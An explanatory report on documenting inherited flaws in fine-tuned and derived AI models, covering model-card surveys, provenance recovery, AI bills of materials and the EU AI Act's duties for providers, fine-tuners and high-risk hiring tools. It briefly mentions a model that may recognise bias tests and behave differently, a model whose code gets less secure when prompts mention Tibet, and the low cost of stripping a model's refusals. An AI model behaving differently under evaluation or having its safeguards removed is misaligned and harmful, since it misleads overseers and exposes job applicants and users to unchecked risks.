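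According to cheema, Anthropic's card contains almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits were not hiring tests, so the 43% does not apply to CVs. But a model that notices that two CVs differ only in the name could well recognise a bias test, so the firm would do better to mix its test cases with realistic applications.

### What surveys of cards found

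*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest large survey of model cards. It covers 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. They found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, on limitations in 17.4%, and on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had cards that covered limitations and 47% had cards that covered evaluation. Evaluation sections tended to give a single overall score rather than results by group.

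Some developers did warn about inherited flaws. One wrote in a model card that the model "may have the same biases" as BERT, the language model it came from. A downstream developer who reads this knows to look at BERT, but not which biases to expect.

By 2025 cards had become more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found cards for 67% of them. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

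Laufer and colleagues also found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that around 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Length is a crude measure of quality, since a short card that links to a thorough parent card may be enough. But a template filled in by fine-tuning software can include only information available to the software, such as training settings, so it can't describe a bias that nobody tested for.

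Cards for derived models also listed fewer languages than those for their parent models, usually English and perhaps a few others. The shorter list may be a sensible description of what the fine-tuner checked, but a firm that reads only the latest card might not learn that the base model was meant to handle Tamil, or think to test the derived model on applicants who speak it.

The licence also changed in 15% of 320,065 links between a parent and a derived model, usually to one with fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. Developers of derived models most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. The next developer would then see no sign of the original restrictions, even if they still applied.

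*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that restrictions of this kind are becoming more common on the models people download. It also reports that 7% of downloads go to models that have been adapted at least twice. A warning on the original model's card appears on the cards of these models only if developers keep it each time they adapt the model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models, using 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the team had replaced many of the indicators, made several stricter and added new companies. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

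Some of the gaps matter directly to a downstream developer. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists six companies that scored zero for basic information about the model: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. One indicator in that group is whether the company names the models from which it derived its own.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If a published bias test was in a model's training data, the model might score well on that test and still treat real applicants unfairly.

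Models with open weights are not always well documented. Wan and colleagues found that two open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 on the index, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in its history. Three others, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Alibaba, whose Qwen models Airbnb uses, scored 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

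These scores measure disclosure, so a company could score well by publishing a thorough account of a badly biased model. That account would still help the firm buying the model, because the firm would know about the bias.

### When the parent is missing

A thorough card for the base model is no use to a firm that doesn't know which base model it is using. Hugging Face lets developers declare a model's parent, its licence and the method they used to adapt it, but many leave some of these fields empty. *Economies of Open Intelligence* sometimes relied on papers and code repositories as well as the card to determine whether a model was derived from another.

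*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* tries to fill some of these gaps automatically. It found that more than half of the entries for licence and adaptation method were blank in a collection of 317,133 language models. The method relies on a configuration file that most language models need in order to load. This file lists settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size.

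Adapting a model tends to change which settings appear in the file. Developers often drop general ones, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, and add ones for a particular task or for compressed weights. The researchers trained classifiers on the names of these settings and the tags on the model's page, then used them to predict the missing licences and adaptation methods.

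Adding the predictions raised the number of family lines with traceable adaptation methods from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning was heavily under-reported. About 37% of the licence sequences identified included incompatible terms, most often because someone had turned a non-commercial model into a commercial one.

The recovered histories are predictions, so some will be wrong. The method also starts from the parent models that developers declare and predicts how they adapted them, so it would not have revealed that Cursor's Composer 2 came from Kimi.

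A configuration file can sometimes identify the parent more directly. The paper reproduces the file of a chatbot called rockchatbot. One line contains "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", the name of a Microsoft model. The classifiers don't use this information because their input includes the names of settings but not their values. A firm can open the file and check, but a developer who wanted to hide the parent could delete the line.

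If the firm suspects a particular parent model and has both sets of weights, it can compare them. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their starting values, so a near match is strong evidence of descent. The comparison won't reveal distillation if the smaller model started from different weights. A customer who rents a model can't make the comparison.

### Component lists and signatures

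An AI bill of materials lists the models and data a model was built from in a file that software can read. Two formats for ordinary software, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, now have fields for models and datasets. The recruitment firm's list would include its ranking model, the exact version and hash of the base model, the file of past applications, and the licences for each. SPDX can record which dataset a model was trained on. CycloneDX can hold an entire model card, including known limitations and fairness assessments.

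A component list is most useful after someone has found a flaw. When CrowdStrike published its results on DeepSeek-R1, an employer with component lists for all its software could have searched them for R1 in minutes. Without them, it would have had to ask each supplier, and some suppliers might not have known whether their software used R1.

The list has to include every kind of parent. For the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, an entry naming only Llama would leave out R1, the parent that had the same bias. Some records are also missing, and the fingerprinting paper argues that these lists will remain theoretical until somebody can recover what developers leave out.

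A digital signature protects the model files themselves. The upstream developer hashes them and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are the ones the developer signed, and changing a single weight makes the check fail. Nguyen and colleagues cite a proposal by Meiklejohn and colleagues to combine signatures with signed statements of where a model came from. These statements matter for fine-tuned models because fine-tuning changes the weights, so the base model's signature no longer matches. The recruitment firm would have to sign its own model and state which base it had used.

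A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the model is fair or secure. If DeepSeek had signed R1, every genuine copy would have passed the check but still written less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet.

A signed statement of origin commits the signer to a claim, which may be useful in a dispute, but nobody can confirm the claim by retraining the model. Signatures also protect only the developers who check them.

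### Does a warning reduce the risk?

Critics can argue that a warning in a model card protects its author more than anyone else. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89% of the limitations sections among the 100 most downloaded models, compared with 12% across all cards. Popular models have more users who might misuse them, so some of this difference reflects reasonable caution. But the difference would also appear if developers wrote these sections to avoid blame.

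NVIDIA's card for Kimi K3 calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility", but makes users responsible for the model's inputs and outputs and for adding safeguards before deployment. It gives them no information about the training data and no bias results to help with this. OpenAI advises against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but a company still built a medical product on it. Nguyen and colleagues cite similar findings from security research that protections on model hubs often work only partly and frequently leave the rest to users.

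A downstream developer can't act on a flaw it doesn't know about, and a specific warning makes testing much faster. Without one, the recruitment firm could spend months testing for every possible bias. If the base model's card reported that CVs listing Tamil scored half a point lower across 2,000 matched pairs, the firm could repeat that test in a day and see whether fine-tuning had removed the gap. The affected applicants could use the result too. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards partly for people who have been harmed by a model and want to seek a remedy.

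There is little evidence that model cards reduce harm. In an experiment, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads of those models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models whose cards they did not change. The experiment did not measure whether the new users chose more suitable models or tested them more carefully, so the cards may have only brought flawed models more users.

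The objection holds for general disclaimers. "This model may be biased" is true of almost every language model, and a developer who reads it learns nothing about what to test. The objection is much less convincing against a measured result reported with the model version, the groups and the test, because the next developer can check it. A card may take 40 minutes to write, but someone has to run the test before the card can include such a result, and neither of Kimi K3's cards includes one for bias.

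## What does the EU AI Act require of the base model's provider, and when does a fine-tuner become one?

The European Union makes some of the information a developer might put in a model card compulsory. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one set of rules for AI models and another for the products that contain them. The rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025 and bind only the provider. The provider is the party that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A party can be a provider even if it is based outside the EU or gives the model away.

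A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because that is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rough test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The recruitment firm's 70-billion-parameter base model easily meets both conditions.

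Whisper might not qualify as a general-purpose model. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to transcribe speech, and concludes that it is not general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. If the same reasoning applies to Whisper, these rules would not require OpenAI to tell Nabla that the model sometimes invents text.

### What the provider must document

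The current legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to do four things. They must keep a technical file on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models). They must write separate documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

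The recruitment firm would receive the documentation for downstream companies. According to a European Commission FAQ, the provider must offer this without waiting for a request. The documentation must give the firm a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" and enable the firm to meet its own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents.

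| What the recruitment firm would want to know | Is it in Annex XII's minimum list? |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Yes |
| Architecture, number of parameters and licence | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it | Yes, where applicable |
| Earlier models from which the developer derived this one | Not as a separate item |
| Results of tests for bias or insecure code | No |
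| Known flaws | No |
| Where to report a problem | No |

Whether a provider has to disclose a known flaw therefore depends on the word "limitations" in Article 53. Suppose the upstream developer has measured that its model scores CVs lower when they list Tamil. The developer could argue that Annex XII has no item for this, that evaluation results belong in the file for authorities, and that Article 53 protects trade secrets. The firm could answer that the annex sets only a minimum, and that nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing about a bias its developer has measured.

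The firm's reading seems stronger, at least for a flaw that affects an intended use, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. The duty also covers only what the provider knows. Article 53 requires the provider to record its tests but does not specify a test for bias, so one that never looked for the flaw would have nothing to disclose.

Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the Commission has assessed it as adequate. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to drawing up model documentation and giving the relevant parts to downstream companies and the AI Office. It includes a Model Documentation Form that covers both audiences.

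The form asks for details such as how much energy the model's training used. According to another European Commission FAQ, a signatory that doesn't know should estimate the amount or record what information it would need to do so. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that signatories also promise to update the documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model. A developer that discovers after release that a documented capability or limit was wrong should therefore correct the documentation. The recruitment firm would still need to notice the correction and work out whether it applied to the version in its product.

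A provider that does not sign the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns that it may send such providers more requests for information, because it will know less about how they work.

### The exemption for free and open-source models

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence may not have to write the technical file or the downstream documentation. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary of training content, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

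The exemption is based on the premise that openness provides enough transparency. This is only partly true for learned flaws, since the developer may have unpublished test results.

A model with open weights qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model. A licence fails this condition if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large companies to get separate permission once they have a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do. Providers may include safety terms that restrict dangerous uses if the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate.

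The provider also must not charge for the model. The Commission treats some indirect arrangements as charging, such as compulsory support contracts or free access that comes with paid advertising. The provider may still sell optional services.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission says the usage information should cover "capabilities, and limitations" at a minimum. An exempt provider therefore has to tell the public something about the model's limitations, even though it does not have to write documentation for downstream companies. If Moonshot relied on the exemption for Kimi K3, a model card without a section on limitations would be hard to reconcile with this guidance, unless the technical report covered them.

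### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The exemption does not cover a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with significant effects across the EU market. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk.

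Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must record serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and attack.

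These are the only duties in the model rules that make a provider look for and address dangerous behaviour. They might not cover biased scoring of CVs, because a systemic risk has to be specific to highly capable models, and much smaller models are biased too. However, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks to address, and a bias that passes into thousands of hiring tools could have large effects. A backdoor that enabled large-scale cyberattacks would fit the definition of systemic risk more easily.

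Incident reports could cover some cases of discrimination. The Commission counts a malfunction of the model as a serious incident if it leads, even indirectly, to one of the harms on the Act's list, which includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. However, these reports go to authorities, and Article 55 does not require the provider to send them to every company that has built on the model, so the recruitment firm might not hear about the incident.

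### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the fine-tuner becomes a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

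For many large language models, the guidelines estimate the computation with a simple formula:

computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. The factor of six comes from counting operations per token: each parameter is used in roughly two when the model makes a prediction, and in four more to calculate how to adjust the weights during training.

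Suppose the upstream developer trained the recruitment firm's base model on 12 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²), or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is a third of this, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the firm fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, it uses 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶), or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is one forty-thousandth of the threshold.

The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out and only the token counts matter. The firm would need to train on more than four trillion tokens to become a provider. If a job application averages 1,000 tokens, the firm's 100 million tokens come from 100,000 applications, and it would need four billion applications to reach the threshold. Each pass through the same data would count, but ten passes would still leave the firm at one four-thousandth of the threshold.

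The base model in this example is also below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, by a factor of two. If the developer had trained it on more than about 24 trillion tokens, the presumption of systemic risk would apply, and the developer would have the Article 55 duties even if it released the model under an open-source licence.

A downstream developer that doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model should estimate it. If it can't, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which depends on whether the original model has systemic risk.

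| What the fine-tuner knows about the original model | Threshold for the modification | Tokens needed to reach it with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Its training took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 trillion |
| Computation unknown, no systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 79 billion |
| Computation unknown, systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.9 trillion |

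If the recruitment firm didn't know how much computation was used to train this base model, the threshold would be about fifty times lower. The firm's fine-tuning would still be nearly 800 times below it. A company that trained a poorly documented model much more heavily could become a provider simply because the upstream developer had kept the figure secret.

The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would meet the threshold at first. Cursor's Composer 2 appears to meet it. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computation as the training of the Kimi base model, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is probably a provider. The Commission treats code as a form of text, so a coding model can count as general-purpose if it can also do a wide range of tasks.

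### Other ways to become a provider

A firm that fine-tunes a rented model may not count as its modifier. The Commission would decide this case by case, and an important factor may be who controls the weights. When a customer uploads data to a fine-tuning service, the original provider usually keeps that control. The Commission treats any later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so there would be no new provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines make this explicit, whereas the consultation draft had the same one-third threshold but did not clearly limit it to downstream developers.

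A downstream company can also become a model's provider without fine-tuning it. Suppose an upstream developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU. If the recruitment firm builds that model into a tool and sells the tool in the EU anyway, the Commission considers the firm to be the model's provider. The firm should check the licence for such an exclusion because, as the provider, it would have to supply documentation about a model that somebody else trained.

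There is less agreement about a fine-tuned model that a company sells under its own name. In Orrick's view, the original provider by implication keeps the duties for a lightly modified model, but they may pass to a company that puts its own name or trademark on it. This exception comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules. Applied broadly, it would turn many downstream developers into providers, because companies usually sell products under their own names. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's FAQ, which says that fine-tuners become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The recruitment firm can probably rely on the FAQ, although neither the FAQ nor the Blue Guide binds a court.

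### What the new provider owes

A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, by adding a description of its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and public summary cover only the data used for the modification. If the fine-tuner is outside the EU, it may also need a representative there.

The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes the modified model does too, so the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties, including evaluation and incident reporting.

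Limiting the duties this way makes sense for a fine-tuner that knows nothing about the original training data. But some flaws, like the belief bias in Itzhak and colleagues' experiments, become visible only after fine-tuning. The original provider might test its model and correctly record no such bias, and the fine-tuner could then describe its own data accurately without mentioning the bias. A fine-tuner that tested the finished model would be better placed to report it, but the Commission's guidance does not clearly require it to document flaws in the whole model.

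Below the threshold, the recruitment firm has no duties under the model rules. If Orrick is right that the original provider remains responsible, that provider is responsible for a model whose later training it has probably never seen. The firm also has separate duties as the maker of a hiring tool, which the Act classes as high-risk, and these begin in December 2027.

### Is computation the right test?

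A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. The House committees cited an estimate that removing most of a Zhipu model's refusals would cost $4,400. If chips cost $2 an hour, that would buy 2,200 chip-hours. With the chips and efficiency that the Commission assumes in one of its worked examples, that is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the lowest fallback threshold. Yet removing the refusals could significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is one of the changes the Commission says should matter.

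Distillation creates a similar problem. A developer can copy many of a large model's behaviours into a small one, but the guidelines don't count the computation used to train the large model. For example, the computation used to train R1 would not count towards the threshold for the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

The Commission concedes that computation is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose this measure because computation is determined by the number of parameters and the amount of data together, and most developers can estimate it. A test of behaviour would be more accurate but harder to apply, especially for small firms. If every derived model on Hugging Face needed its own legal documents, developers would probably use templates for many of them, as they already do for model cards.

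Another reason is that a modification above the threshold probably uses a lot of new data, which makes a copyright policy and a public summary worthwhile. The Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change a model's systemic risk. But the original provider can't foresee every small modification either, as the Zhipu example suggests.

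The Commission defends a relative threshold on the grounds of equal treatment. Training on a given amount of text takes more computation for a large model than for a small one, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed threshold sooner. A relative threshold avoids this, but it favours people who modify models that were originally trained on a lot of data. One model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, while another has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion. A developer would become a provider after tuning the larger model on 1.1 trillion tokens, but could tune the smaller one on almost 12 trillion without becoming a provider.

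Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a modification using less compute than the threshold was significant. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes the lack of detail about what counts as a significant change. A developer who removed safeguards could cite the Commission's FAQ, which mentions only the one-third test, to argue that the change was not significant. A list of changes that always count as significant, such as removing protections against helping with weapons, would make the rule clearer without affecting the recruitment firm.

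There is no clear evidence that the Commission revised the guidelines in 2026. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it describes the contents of the 2025 version, so both dates are probably wrong. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change Article 53. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market develop.

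### Enforcement

Providers had these duties for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that downstream developers already hold.

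Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model, so a version released in late 2026 may still have the 2027 deadline. The recruitment firm should therefore ask the provider when the underlying model first reached the EU market.

If a provider breaks the rules, the firm can complain under Article 89(2), which gives this right to companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. The firm fills in a form in any official EU language, shows that it qualifies as a downstream provider, and gives reasons and, if possible, evidence. It cannot complain anonymously, so a firm that depends on the provider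 for its main product may hesitate, even though the Commission promises to keep complaints confidential.

The complaint has to be about a breach of Articles 53 to 55. The firm could complain that it never received the required documentation, or that the documentation left out a limitation the provider knew about, but not merely that the model is biased. If the provider is exempt as an open-source developer, the firm has no right to the downstream documentation. The complaints page does not mention compensation, so a successful complaint might lead to better documents but would not pay for retesting or for harm to applicants.

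The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies worldwide. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists their subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

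The requests followed a series of security incidents at leading AI companies. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that providers had to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

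None of this coverage mentions the documentation that providers owe to downstream companies. The AI Office may have asked about it, but the office has clearly made other issues its public priorities, and it has limited capacity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those fail. A small firm that needs to know about a flaw before its next product release could therefore wait a long time for an answer.

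## Who must do what in the EU when the fine-tuned model goes into a high-risk system?

The recruitment firm's fine-tuning is far too light to make the firm the provider of a general-purpose model, but it has other duties because it sells a hiring tool. The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, which include recruitment, or if it is part of certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data used to develop it, make it accurate enough and monitor it after the sale. Some of this work depends on facts that only the base model's developer knows.

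Article 25 of the Act sets out how a company can become the provider and what others in the chain must do to help. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, strengthened that article and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), the package was adopted on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July.

### How a company becomes the provider

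The recruitment firm is a provider under the Act's ordinary definition because it develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. The weights it downloaded were only a model, which the firm turned into a system by adding an interface, prompts and a way of ranking applicants.

Article 25 covers companies that start from somebody else's finished system. The amended text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, lists three ways they can become providers. The simplest is rebranding. A staffing agency that put its own name on the firm's hiring tool would become the provider, although a contract could allocate the duties differently.

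A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose, and the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements).

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) illustrates this with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, so the retailer becomes the provider and needs a new conformity assessment. Daniel Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, in a series with support or input from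 members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

Finally, a company can become the provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In another of CERRE's examples, a company rents access to a general-purpose assistant, sends it CVs with a job description, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has not changed the assistant technically, but it is now the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether a company becomes the provider if HR staff only use its general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees.

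### What the firm cannot do alone

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists, for several of the provider's duties, what suppliers may need to pass on. The last column of the table applies this list to the recruitment firm.

| Duty | What the firm can do alone | What it may need from its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Work out how employers might use or misuse the tool | The risks the developer found, tested for and reduced |
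| Data governance (Article 10) | Check its own file of past applications | The make-up of the training data, known gaps and results of bias checks |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Log events on its own servers | Logs from the supplier's servers, if it rents the model |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Test the finished tool on different groups | Known triggers for poor performance, and security weaknesses |
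| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect shortlist figures from employers | Warnings about new flaws, and updates |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report and investigate its own | Incidents in other products that use the same model |

Data governance is the hardest of these requirements. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. If this applies to the base model's pretraining data, the firm cannot show compliance, because it has never seen that data. If it applies only to the data the firm used for fine-tuning and testing, the firm can comply alone, but the requirement would not cover the most likely source of an inherited bias. Schnurr's list includes data used to train upstream models.

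The firm is better placed to check accuracy. Schnurr accepts that a provider can in principle test the finished system independently, and the firm could measure its tool's scores for each group without help. It would have far more trouble finding a backdoor.

Nobody outside the firm has to check its tool before it goes on sale. The only Annex III systems that currently involve outside assessment bodies are biometric ones, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the Omnibus text that Parliament adopted in June. Small companies can also use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, but their tools must still meet the same standard.

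The Omnibus makes some bias testing easier. Testing whether a tool marks down an ethnic or religious group may require personal data that EU law specially protects. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Act already gave them a similar permission, and the Omnibus extends it to developers of other systems and models. The base model's developer can therefore use such data to test for bias too, but Article 4a does not require it to.

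Anyone who collects sensitive data under this permission may not give another party access to it. If the firm found a bias against one ethnic group, it could send the upstream developer its results but not the sensitive records it used to get them. The firm might have to write artificial CVs that trigger the same behaviour so that the developer could reproduce the flaw.

The employer is the deployer and has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the tool, monitor it, and tell the firm about serious incidents. These duties don't require the employer to investigate the base model.

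### What the provider of the original system must share

If the firm had built its tool on a general-purpose assistant instead of downloaded weights, Article 25(2) would require the assistant's provider to cooperate with the firm. The original Act required "necessary information" and reasonable technical access but did not specify the details. The amended version lists documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing and validation.

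This is much clearer than the documentation duty for general-purpose models. If the assistant's provider had measured lower scores for CVs that list Tamil, it could hardly deny that this was a known limitation, though it could still invoke trade secrets to try to withhold some details.

A provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that the Act leaves open where this notice should appear and whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. The exception is reasonable because a company with millions of customers cannot know what they all build. But adding a sentence to the terms of use is easy, so cautious providers may do it by default. A firm that built a hiring tool despite the notice would have all the duties of a provider and no right to help under Article 25(2).

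### What a model supplier must agree to

Because the recruitment firm started from a model, it has to rely on Article 25(4). This requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of what a supplier might provide, where models had previously been covered only as components.

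*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The final text includes models in Article 25(4), but the more specific list in Article 25(2) still binds only providers of systems. A model supplier therefore has no express duty to disclose failure modes. The firm can argue that it needs to know them to manage the tool's risks, but it has to get disclosure written into the agreement.

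In Schnurr's view, each of the firm's requests for information must be necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and a supplier may refuse broad or speculative questions. He also suggests that the more a component shapes the system's risks, the more the provider should be able to ask about it. By that measure, the firm could ask a great deal about its base model, which largely determines how applicants are ranked. Schnurr recommends starting with the documentation form in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but expects that high-risk uses may need more.

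A small firm also has little power to negotiate with a large developer. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these contracts. The German AI association KIBV (2026) wanted lawmakers to stop companies from using contracts to shift compliance duties onto smaller providers, but the amended Article 25 contains no such ban.

### Downloaded weights and the missing contract

Article 25(4) does not apply to suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The developer of the firm's base model therefore has to reach a written agreement with the firm, even if it gives the model away. But the firm downloaded the model's files, and the developer may not know that the firm exists.

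| What the firm builds on | Help under Article 25(2)? | Agreement under Article 25(4)? | Model documentation under Article 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rented general-purpose assistant | Yes, unless its provider has ruled out high-risk use | Yes, but unclear if its provider has ruled out high-risk use | Perhaps only for the assistant's maker |
| A general-purpose model rented under a contract | No | Yes | Yes |
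| A downloaded open-source general-purpose model | No | Required, but usually nobody has negotiated one | Often no, because of the open-source exemption |
| A downloaded open-source model for one narrow task | No | No | No |

Whisper could fall in the last row. If it does, a company that built a high-risk medical product on it would have no right under these rules to information from OpenAI.

Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT give permission to use the files and disclaim warranties. They don't specify what the developer will tell a company that has to comply with the AI Act, so they don't replace the agreement that the recruitment firm is missing.

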